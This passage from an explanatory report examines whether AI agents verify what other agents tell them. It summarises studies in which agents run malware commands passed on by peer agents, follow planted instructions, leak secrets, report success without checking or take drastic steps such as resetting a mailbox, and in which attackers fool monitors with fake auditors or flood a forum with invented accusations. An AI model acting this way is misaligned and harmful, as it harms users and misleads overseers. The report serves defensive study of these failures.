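A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the tool can see inside the agent, it also checks which programs the agent called. The tool learns the normal pattern of calls from the in-scope requests and compares the other runs with that pattern. If the agent calls its declared weather service for an out-of-scope request, the tool halves the score. If the agent uses a tool that fits none of its declared skills, its whole trust score drops to zero.

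This catches some failures that aren't visible in the replies alone. An agent may refuse a request after it has already called an undeclared tool. It may also answer a question about the weather in Tokyo from memory, although its card implies live data. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses, where a request uses the same vocabulary as the agent's real skill. But it doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often they failed, so the results show what AgentTrust can detect, not how often agents break their declarations.

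AgentTrust also treats the card as a limit on what an agent should do, while the A2A specification describes skills as things an agent is likely to do well. A weather agent that correctly reports last winter's snowfall hasn't clearly violated its card, even if the card doesn't list that task. A low score may therefore mean that the card is incomplete.

Red Hat acknowledges that the scoring model may share the tested agent's blind spots, and that the method works best for agents with few tools and for single requests. A deceptive agent might also recognise a test and behave well during it. For the route planner, the tool would detect a call to an undeclared database if it could see the agent's calls, but not a copy that the operator's web server made before the agent received the request.

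### Signed messages from cars and ships

Connected cars sign their position messages. To keep roadside receivers from tracking drivers, the certificates contain no name or number plate, and each car changes certificates regularly. The US design gives a car about 20 certificates valid for the same week and has it switch every few minutes. A receiver can check that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that the signature matches. With 50 other cars in range, it may have to do this 500 times a second.

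Valid signatures under two certificates don't prove that there are two cars. A dishonest car could use all 20 of its certificates at once to appear as 20 vehicles, which is a form of Sybil attack. If the authority revokes a car, it can publish a value that lets receivers recognise all of that car's later certificates without letting them link its earlier ones.

Software agents usually need to keep the same identity for a long time to build a reputation, whereas a car changes identity often to protect its driver. A route planner that changed its key every five minutes couldn't build a record with the shop.

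The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) combines AIS with faster data channels, including satellite links. Amendments that IMO adopted in 2026 will allow ships to carry it instead of AIS. VDES doesn't by itself authenticate position reports. Ships with VDES still send them on the AIS channels in the AIS format, so that ships with older equipment can read them. A standard AIS position report has 168 bits, which is too few to hold a common type of digital signature that takes 512.

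A ship could send the signature separately over one of the new channels, but the receiver would need equipment that can match it to the report and a trusted list of ships' keys. Until shipping authorities agree on such a scheme, a forger can imitate a VDES ship's position reports as easily as any other ship's.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The first stable version of A2A appeared in March 2026, followed by a minor update in May. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that the foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data.

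The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Discovery* (July 2026) discusses how an agent can find tools and other agents before or during a task. It is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard.

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argued in a white paper that existing methods work reasonably well inside one organisation but face more difficulty when agents cross organisational boundaries or pass their authority on to other agents. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper asking for comments on applying existing identity standards to agents.

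*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that an agent's identity should link its operator, web address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. An A2A card must include the address and the agent's version, but naming the operator is optional. The card has no standard field for the agent's underlying model, spending limit or past behaviour.

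## Do language-model agents check what other agents tell them?

A signature or attestation can establish which agent sent a message, but the receiving agent still has to decide whether to act on it. In experiments, language-model agents often act on other agents' messages without checking them, and some continue after another agent has warned them. How often this happens depends on the model, its tools and the software that carries the messages.

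### A harmful command from another agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, tested whether 18 language models would install malicious software on a computer they could operate. The command to install it reached the model in one of three ways. In the direct test, it came in the user's message. In the document test, the user asked an ordinary question, and the agent looked up a file with the command hidden in it. In the peer test, one agent read the file but couldn't run commands, so it passed the command to a second agent that could.

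The results differ a lot between two versions of the paper.

| Route | Models that ran the command, earlier version | Models that ran the command, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the current version, the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. The earlier version describes a single command, so the extra attempts probably explain much of the rise.

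The best-known claim from this work is that models that refuse a user will obey another agent. The current figures support this for fewer models than the earlier ones did, because only Llama 4 still refused the user's direct request. Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all refused the command when it was in the document but ran it when it came from another agent.

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents must explain the difference, because the agents were otherwise identical. But the second agent's job was to run whatever instructions it received and return the output. It also received only the bare command, while the user's message and the document surrounded the command with urgent, pushy wording that could have looked suspicious. A fairer comparison would have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same job.

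In a further test, whether the models carried out another agent's command depended on the tool they had. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections. All three misused it when the command came from a user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent, because they picked out the network address and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool for searching files, all three carried out the other agent's command.

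In the direct test, five models identified the command as malicious but ran it anyway. In the document and peer tests, the user received a correct answer to the original question even when the attack succeeded, so the reply gave no sign of a problem. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Telling an agent whom to trust

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, deliberately varied the trust between agents. In each of their 19 scenarios, one agent holds confidential information and another asks for help. In one, a gold warehouse catches fire, and an employee asks the manager for the warehouse code so that he can help move the gold.

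The researchers label their trust levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but set them through the wording of the prompt. At the low level, the manager doesn't trust the employee "at all", and at the high level trusts him "very much". The middle-level prompt appears not to mention trust. A conversation counts as a leak if the agent reveals more than the task requires. The table shows average leak rates for four models under AgentScope, a program for running several agents together.

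| Model | Low trust | Middle | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Leaks rose with trust in every model. The researchers ran 1,488 conversations, only about four for each combination of scenario, trust level, model and software, so the averages are more reliable than the results for single scenarios. The definition of a leak is also strict. It appears to include sharing the code to save the gold, which may be sensible because the manager can't save it alone. In that scenario, GPT and DeepSeek leaked in every run at the middle and high trust levels and in none at the low level.

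Xu and colleagues give good evidence that trust increases leaks, but little evidence that it helps agents do useful work. They also conclude that more trust makes agents more successful at their tasks, but the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as its leak rates, and the two measures they define both concern leaks. The numbers may match because the second agent's task in many scenarios is to obtain the secret.

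The leak rate also depended on the software that ran the agents. At low trust, DeepSeek leaked in 12% of conversations under AgentScope and 38% under AutoGen.

Two defences reduced the leaks at high trust. When the researchers divided each secret among several agents, Llama-3-8B's leak rate fell from 71% to 38%. When they added a guardian agent to review replies, it fell to 36%. At low trust, dividing secrets raised that model's leak rate from 5% to 15%, and adding the guardian raised it to 9%. The researchers attribute the increase from dividing secrets to extra messages that their strict measure counts as exposure.

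An agent that shares more with someone it has been told to trust is partly following instructions. The agent also had no tool for checking who was asking. The lesson for operators is that a friendly line in a prompt about trusting colleagues can undo an instruction to keep a secret.

### One risky agent among four

Agents in these two studies had little evidence against the message they received. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark in which such evidence can appear. An orchestrator receives a task, such as freeing disk space, and can consult four subagents. One has a hidden goal of ignoring risks, carrying out an attack or gaining control of the work, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so a subagent can do damage only if the orchestrator gives it the work.

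The benchmark has 30 scenarios, each with 63 versions that combine seven ways of labelling the subagents, three hidden goals and three rules for how many subagents to consult. The researchers tested a stronger and a cheaper orchestrator model from each of the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. They ran each model under one or more of three *harnesses*, the programs that run the agents and pass messages between them. This gave 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

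In one run, a user asked for a summary of a web page about computer chips. The page contained a planted instruction to change a phone number in the user's contacts file. One subagent recognised the trick, but another had already changed the number. The orchestrator, GLM-4.7, then had the second subagent write the summary and reported success without ever checking the contacts file.

Across the 16 systems, orchestrators adopted the risky answer or let it govern their work in an average of 72.0% of cases where another subagent contradicted it. The next table gives this rate under OpenCode, the harness with the most models, and a 0-to-100 score for the harm left at the end of all runs.

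| Orchestrator | Acted on a contradicted risky answer | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | 27.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 13.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 17.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 34.3 |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 17.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 31.3 |

The 72% may rest on few runs. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which a risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. If those are the runs behind the 72%, only about 1,000 runs included a contradiction, and the 100% for Kimi K2.6 could come from a small number of them. A language model judged the runs, and on a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts about this measure 92.7% of the time.

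The two Kimi models acted on contradicted answers most often but had the lowest harm scores. A model can act on a risky subagent's answer without doing the dangerous part. In one run, Kimi K3 based its decision mainly on the risky subagent's answer about downloading some code, but it refused to download it and asked the user for an address it could verify. But under OpenClaw, another harness, Minimax-M2.5 acted on contradicted answers in 90.9% of cases and had the worst harm score of all, 42.0.

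The orchestrator often received no contradiction. Even when it consulted all four subagents, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer. Some harnesses also failed to deliver answers that could have helped. The orchestrator could see a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested.

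Consulting all four subagents cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5% of tasks with an unsafe answer. But the share of those tasks in which the risk spread further fell only five percentage points, from 28.6%. Some of the extra subagents supported the risky answer.

Timing mattered more. The risk spread in 13.4% of cases when all four subagents replied and the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it changed course afterwards. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

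### What a false label changes

The labels showed the orchestrator a subagent's model, its tier (stronger or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. In other versions, the researchers hid, swapped or reversed the labels.

Orchestrators obtained the risky answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed, so the labels strongly affected whom the orchestrators asked. The labels had less effect on the final decision. The risky answer determined what subagents did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

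Some of the difference may come from the models behind the labels. Mao and colleagues used four line-ups of subagents but didn't test every line-up with every kind of label. In their examples of a label changing an outcome, the line-up changes too. A cleaner test would keep the same four subagents and change only their labels.

The orchestrators also favoured models from their own family. In mixed line-ups, the subagent that actually belonged to the orchestrator's family received a share of the work about 20 percentage points larger than an even split. This could make errors harder to catch. When the correction came from a model in the same family, the risky answer was still preferred in 24.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family.

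### Why proving identity can make judgement worse

Mao and colleagues tested three defences meant to stop false labels from misleading orchestrators, including proof that a label is genuine. They used Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The table gives the harm scores.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Attest the labels | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
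| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised the harm score under all three harnesses, but the increase under OpenClaw was tiny. The researchers say this happens because attestation keeps the label in view and makes it more credible.

For example, suppose a label names a model whose advice is sound 90% of the time, while an impostor's advice is sound half the time. An orchestrator that is 75% sure the label is genuine should put the chance that the advice is sound at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%. If attestation rules out an impostor, the orchestrator can reasonably raise that estimate to 90%.

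Suppose another subagent then reports a problem, and such a report is nine times as likely when the advice is bad as when it is sound. The report lowers the odds that the advice is sound from 9:1 to 1:1, so the orchestrator should no longer rely on it. An orchestrator that takes "verified" to mean that the advice has passed a check may dismiss the report and keep relying on the advice.

Even the 90% would be too high in TrustFork. The danger comes from the risky subagent's hidden goal, so the subagent can be exactly the model its label names. The model's good record on ordinary work doesn't show how it behaves with that goal. Similarly, the tanker Sanchi broadcast a false course under its real name.

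In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a documentation job to a subagent correctly labelled as GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model in the same family. The subagent described some planted instructions in the code but left them active. A reviewer running Kimi K3 warned that the instructions still worked. Luna sent the warning back to the first subagent, accepted its report that the job was complete, and left the instructions in place. Attestation would have confirmed that the first subagent's label was genuine.

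But support for the explanation is limited. The researchers also scored how much authority orchestrators gave subagents beyond what the evidence supported. Attestation raised that score by 1.0 point under OpenCode and 0.2 under OpenClaw, but didn't change it under Pi. Under Pi, attestation improved six of the other seven measures. The results come from one orchestrator model, so another might handle attested labels better.

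Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence, improving 20 of 24 results (eight measures under three harnesses). It particularly helped orchestrators notice risks. But the harm score rose slightly under two of the three harnesses, so the orchestrators' apparently better decisions did not clearly make outcomes safer.

### Passing for the owner

Proof of identity is more useful when the question is who may give an agent orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had 20 AI researchers try to break a group of agents over two weeks in February 2026. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines, and people talked to them through Discord. Each agent had an owner, who controlled its permissions.

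In one case, someone on Discord convinced an agent that they were its owner by changing their display name. Discord users can change their display names freely, but each account keeps a permanent identification number. An agent could store its owner's number and compare it with the sender's before carrying out a privileged request. This check would be easy to run and would confirm that the sender is the owner, unless someone had taken over the owner's account.

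Checking the number wouldn't help if the agent also obeys people it knows aren't its owner. In another case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher approved a more drastic step, it reset its email account, reported that the reset was complete and lost access to its mail. It hadn't properly verified that the secret was gone, but an agent or person who relied on its report could have assumed that the secret was no longer accessible.

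The researchers were looking for failures, so these cases show what can happen, not how often. They also report some unsuccessful attempts to cause failures. Their set-up let untrusted people talk to agents directly, which OpenClaw's developers warn against.

### Scoring the messages

An operator can also have a program judge each message before it reaches an agent. The filter that He and colleagues built, mentioned earlier, uses the attention inside a language model. As a model reads, components called attention heads assign weights to the words before the current one. The researchers found that misleading messages produce different patterns of weights from ordinary messages.

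Their filter runs on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For each head position, the filter averages the weight on the message across the layers, which gives 32 numbers, a₁ to a₃₂. It then calculates

probability of a problem = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁a₁ + … + w₃₂a₃₂

The values of b and w come from training on example messages. The filter makes this calculation six times, once each for factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor language. If any of the six probabilities is above its threshold, the filter blocks the message. It sends uncertain factual claims to a second model that can use a search engine.

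The researchers compared this filter with two simpler methods on physics questions, programming tasks, general questions and maths problems, using four kinds of attack.

| Method | Malicious messages caught | Ordinary messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 77–90% | 6.7–9.6% |
| Asking a language model to rate the message | 50–68% | 4.2–10.1% |
| Measuring how surprising the wording is | 43–65% | 2.3–6.3% |

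The researchers caught more attacks by analyzing attention patterns than by asking GPT-4o to rate the messages. A model's internal workings may therefore contain signs of a problem that its answer to a direct question doesn't reveal, although the two methods used different models.

The filter also blocks useful messages. When there was no attack, it raised the agents' error rate by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the task and how the agents were connected. The figures below are for four agents in a chain answering physics questions, with an attack that alters an agent's role description so that the agent makes subtle mistakes.

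| | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Filter | 43.8% | 51.4% |

The filter raises the error rate by 2.1 points in ordinary use and lowers it by 17.9 points under attack. If every error matters equally, the filter is worth using when attackers interfere with more than 2.1 / (2.1 + 17.9), or about 10%, of tasks. For programming tasks in which every agent can talk to every other, the filter adds 4.1 points and removes 13.4, so the threshold rises to about 23%. Many operators probably face attacks less often than that, so they would need to reserve the filter for messages where a successful attack would do much more harm than an ordinary error.

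He and colleagues also recorded each agent's messages and removed an agent if the filter had flagged more than 80% of its recent ones. This caught every malicious agent in their tests and removed no honest ones. But an attacker could escape by sending bad messages less often. If the filter catches 85% of bad messages and wrongly flags 7% of good ones, an agent's expected flag rate passes 80% only when about 94% of its messages are bad.

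Most of the six tests concern how a message reads. The message "All 225 tests passed" is clear, relevant and grammatical even if it is false, and a web search is unlikely to find the result of a private test run.

### Agents that do check

Language-model agents vary in how often they check what other agents tell them. In TrustFork, agents checked independently before the relevant action in 46.8% of OpenCode tasks and 37.0% of Pi tasks. Under OpenClaw the average was 19.0%, but the models differed greatly. GLM-5.2 checked in 62.7% of tasks and let the risk spread in 10.2%, while Minimax-M2.5 checked in 7.5% and let it spread in 56.8%. The two models also differ in other ways, so checking may not explain the whole gap in spread. Across all 16 systems, checking and spread were only moderately correlated (−0.39).

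In all four families, the stronger model also moved work to a different subagent more often than the cheaper one when new evidence arrived. This suggests that some of the problem may shrink as models improve. But GPT-5.6 Sol still acted on a contradicted risky answer almost half the time, and that was the lowest rate under OpenCode.

That result is surprising given how well GPT-5.6 Sol did in Chu and Huang's trust game. But the game stated the costs and rules, whereas a TrustFork orchestrator has to notice for itself that something might be wrong, while a user waits for it to finish the task. A model that scores well in a trust game may therefore still have a weakness that appears in ordinary work.

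Agents may notice a crude lie more easily than a plausible request. Xu and colleagues found a leak rate of 20% in scenarios with obvious impersonation, compared with 41% for emergencies and requests outside an agent's normal duties.

Making agents more suspicious can also do harm if checks take too long, as in Chen's password game. In TrustFork, the main drawback of forcing a check before each action was the added time. Under OpenCode, the rule raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds, but the work was more complete and useful. Under OpenClaw, the same rule made the work more useful but made six of the eight measures worse. The orchestrator there often had to check the risky answer without seeing the safer ones.

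## Can other agents do the checking?

An agent that can't check a declaration itself can ask other agents whether they support it. Their support, or *corroboration*, adds evidence only if they had a way to detect a false declaration. It adds much more if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose three ships each report that the vessel ahead of the autonomous ship is at anchor, and each ship is wrong in 10% of such reports. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if all three repeat the vessel's AIS status, and that status is wrong 10% of the time, all three are wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single report.

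Even a small shared fault can make it much more likely that all three ships are wrong. Suppose something, such as a GPS spoofer, misleads all three at once 1% of the time, and separate mistakes bring each ship's total error rate to 10%. All three are then wrong in about 1.07% of cases, almost eleven times as often as if their errors were independent. Asking more ships can't bring this below 1%, because the shared fault misleads them too. The autonomous ship would learn more from one ship that has checked the vessel by radar than from ten that have read its broadcast.

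### Copies of one language model

Operators sometimes give several language-model agents the same question and take the majority answer. Copies of one model can give different answers, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A vote removes many of the errors this randomness causes, but if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, the copies may all agree on the wrong answer.

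Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models that were both wrong gave the same answer.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
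| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no published link between the two models.

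Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models should agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. But whatever causes the overlap, it makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and they pick wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is wrong about once in 244 times. If instead the second model fails on half the questions the first gets wrong, and they give the same answer in 60% of those shared failures, as on Helm, an agreed answer is wrong about once in 29 times. That's still better than one in ten for a single model, but a receiver who assumed independence would be far too confident.

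In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group "knows" the answer, since 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

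An operator may be able to choose models that fail together less often by comparing how they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, to compare the writing of 38 models. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, using a score on which 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. After they allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between difference in writing patterns and shared wrong answers was only −0.22, so writing patterns are a weak guide to which models to combine.

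These studies tested models on exam-style questions, but a checking agent can also gather evidence. If three different models only read a coding agent's report that "tests passed", they all depend on that report. Even a copy of the coding agent's own model could rerun the tests on the code and get a result that contradicts the report, though it might choose the wrong tests. Access to separate evidence is therefore probably more valuable here than a different model.

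### Agents that follow one another

Agents can also lose their independence if they talk to each other before answering. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

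Reid and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before showing it the others', varying the order in which agents contribute, and adding an agent whose job is to disagree. They also recommend mixing models, but acknowledge that AI Village already mixed them. In support, they cite Kim's 60% figure as covering more than 350 models, though it applies only to the 71 on Helm. Collecting answers separately preserves whatever independence the agents start with, but doesn't help if they have all read the same false report.

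### Agreement when someone lies

Agents that act together have a further problem, because a liar can tell each of them something different. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses this in a model where one participant sends an order to the rest. All the honest receivers must act on the same order, and if the sender is honest, it must be the order the sender gave. Every message arrives and receivers know who sent it, but a liar can misreport what others have said. Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to cope with f liars, or four for one liar and seven for two.

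To see why three aren't enough, suppose agent A tells B and C to "go" or "wait", and B and C then tell each other what A said.

| Who lies | What A tells B | What C says A told it |
|---|---|---|
| C lies, and A told both to go | "Go" | "Wait" |
| A lies, and told C to wait | "Go" | "Wait" |

B receives the same messages either way, so because it must go if A is honest, it also goes if A is lying. When A lies, C receives "wait" from A and "go" from B, as it would if A had honestly told both to wait and B were lying. C must wait in that second case, so it also waits when A lies. B goes while C waits, and the honest agents fail to agree.

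A fourth agent, D, solves this. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each follows the majority of the three reports it then has. If A lies, the three honest receivers end up with the same reports and therefore the same majority. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each have two true reports and one false one.

Signatures also solve it, because C can no longer invent an order from A. If A signs both "go" and "wait", B and C can show each other the signed orders and take an action they agreed on in advance, such as waiting. Lamport and colleagues proved that honest agents can then agree despite any number of liars. But this requires messages to arrive within a known time. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that if the agents don't know how long a message may take, tolerating f liars requires 3f + 1 participants even with signatures.

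Agreement doesn't make a claim true. If four ships had used this method to share the tanker Sanchi's broadcast, they would all have agreed on a false course. Lamport and colleagues make the same point about computers in a missile defence system. The computers can agree on what one radar reported, but they need several radars to guard against a wrong reading.

### One party posing as many

The 3f + 1 rule depends on the number of participants, so an attacker can defeat it by inventing some, much as one car can use 20 certificates to appear as 20 vehicles. John Douceur described these *Sybil attacks* in a 2002 paper and argued that they are almost always possible in practice unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Under the rule, a group with ten honest agents can tolerate four liars but not five, because five liars would bring the group to 15 participants and the rule requires 16.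 An attacker would therefore need only five false identities, and some public agent registries charge less than a cent for each.

Reid and colleagues report that researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Running many agents isn't necessarily deceptive, but a receiver should count agents under one operator's control as a single witness, which requires knowing who operates them. One approach is to give each person at most one credential, from which all of their agents' identities derive. Reid and colleagues warn that the usual ways to check that each person has only one, such as official documents and phone numbers, are hard to use on a large scale.

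Robots that communicate by radio can use physical evidence to check each other's identities. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, by Gil, Kumar, Katabi and Rus, describes a robot that measures how strongly a Wi-Fi signal arrives from each direction, including reflections off walls. This gives a profile that depends on where the transmitter is. If one robot sends messages under five names from the same place, the five profiles nearly match, and the receiver can give those messages less weight. The profiles are hard to fake because the attacker can't easily control the paths that the signals take.

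This method may mistake two honest robots close together for one, and an attacker with five separate transmitters could still pass as five robots. It could in principle help at sea, since AIS signals for several fake vessels would all come from the same direction if they were broadcast from one antenna. It doesn't work for agents that communicate over the internet, because messages relayed through servers carry no such trace of where they came from.

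### How attackers captured the checking

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on each other's posts, and those votes affected their reputations.

In one test, the attacker manipulated an agent into posting a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and add invented support. Others joined in, and the post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that had posted the warning wrote 108 of them. Some agents made up details, such as that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

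A receiver that counted commenters would have seen what looked like dozens of witnesses to a claim the attacker had invented. It couldn't easily have traced the comments to a common source, because the attacker never posted. In another test, an agent rewrote the attacker's request in its own words before passing it on, which removed any sign of where it came from.

In another test, the attacker exploited agents' attempts to check. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each contacted the victim about the same fictitious audit. Each message named the other two agents as independent auditors who could confirm the audit, so a victim that followed this advice was checking the claim with agents the attacker controlled.

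Many agents complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another added text from the attacker to its own permanent instructions. One agent reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs didn't support this. Some agents refused, and one explained that "a chorus is not a credential". The victims would have been safer asking their own users or looking up the auditors in a directory they already trusted.

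Microsoft Research gives no success rates, and the agents ran on a mixture of models, some as old as GPT-4o. The tests therefore show that these attacks can work, but not how often they work against current agents.

The agents' tendency to follow one another sometimes helped them too. One agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. But a popular post could presumably spread bad advice in the same way.

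### Why everyone may leave the check to someone else

One good check of a broadcast could protect every receiver, so each has a reason to wait for another to check. Game theorists call this the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose a declaration is false 1% of the time, and each ship that relies on a false one loses 1,000 minutes. A ship that never checks then loses an average of 10 minutes per declaration. A perfect check takes 5 minutes, and any ship that makes one warns the rest.

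A lone ship would always check. If several ships decide separately, checking and waiting are equally good for a ship when 5 = 10 × (the chance that no other ship checks), so that chance must be one half. If there are N ships and each checks with probability q, then (1 − q)^(N − 1) = 1/2.

| Ships that receive the broadcast | Chance that a given ship checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
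| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

More receivers therefore make it more likely that nobody checks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) mentions a similar risk when agents spread approval requests among several reviewers and each assumes that the others will catch problems. It gives no data on how often this happens. At sea, the duty of lookout avoids this risk by making every ship responsible for its own checks. Ships repeat a lot of each other's work as a result, but they also produce separate observations.

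A group can save work by assigning the check to one ship, such as the nearest. With 100 ships, one 5-minute check saves the group 1,000 minutes on average. But if that ship's radar is faulty, its mistake misleads all 100. Assigning two ships with different equipment would add 5 minutes of work and remove much of that risk. The other ships must also be able to authenticate the result, or an attacker could send a false all-clear.

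An assigned checker might also skip the work and report no problems. Sharing the cost doesn't prevent this, because the checker can collect its payment without checking. The group could plant declarations it knows to be false and penalise a checker that misses one. If a check costs 5 and 2% of declarations are planted, the penalty must exceed 250 to make skipping unprofitable. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors to test human reviewers, and the same method should work for agents if they can't recognise the planted cases.

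A reward for each false declaration found would also encourage checking. If 1% of declarations are false, the reward would have to exceed 500 to cover the cost of the checks. A reward that large could tempt a checker to create false declarations and then report them.

### Controls between organisations

Assigning checks and penalties is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because no single company can inspect or instruct them all. Reid and colleagues recommend that these companies agree on common rules and build shared systems to support them. The table gives some of their main controls.

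| Control | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity system | Any participant can check who is responsible for an agent | Whether the agent's claims are true |
| Signed records in a shared log | A company can't secretly change its account later | Whether the account was accurate at the start |
| Origin tags on data and instructions | Receivers can see whether several reports have one source | Information that entered without a tag |
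| Joint testing | Companies can find failures that appear only when their agents interact | Changes made after the test |
| Shared incident reports | One company's failure can warn the others | Failures that nobody notices |

Origin tags would have been particularly useful on Microsoft's platform, where they could have shown that many of the comments went back to one post.

Two honest agents with valid signatures can still misunderstand each other. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. To prevent this, the agents should use an agreed vocabulary and confirm the terms before the deal becomes binding.

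In another of their examples, a company cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing. A cooling-off period would also give the company time to cancel.

On the open internet, agents may have no common rules. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unknown agent there as untrusted, however cooperative it seems, because an attacker can fake a good record. A company can limit how much its agent may risk with an unknown agent, restrict its own agent's tools, and treat the output of other people's tools as information and never as instructions. It can do this without anyone else's cooperation, whereas shared identity and reputation systems need many organisations to take part.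 Reid and colleagues describe the systems available on the open internet as largely immature.

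## Should the default be trust or doubt?

The Australian report advises treating every unknown agent on the open internet as untrusted. This is a *default*, a rule for when a receiver has no particular reason to believe or disbelieve a declaration. Philosophers have disagreed for more than 250 years about whether the default should be trust or doubt, and judges and security engineers have had to choose one. Most of them were thinking about people, so a reason that holds for a neighbour or a driver may not hold for a software agent.

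### The case for trust

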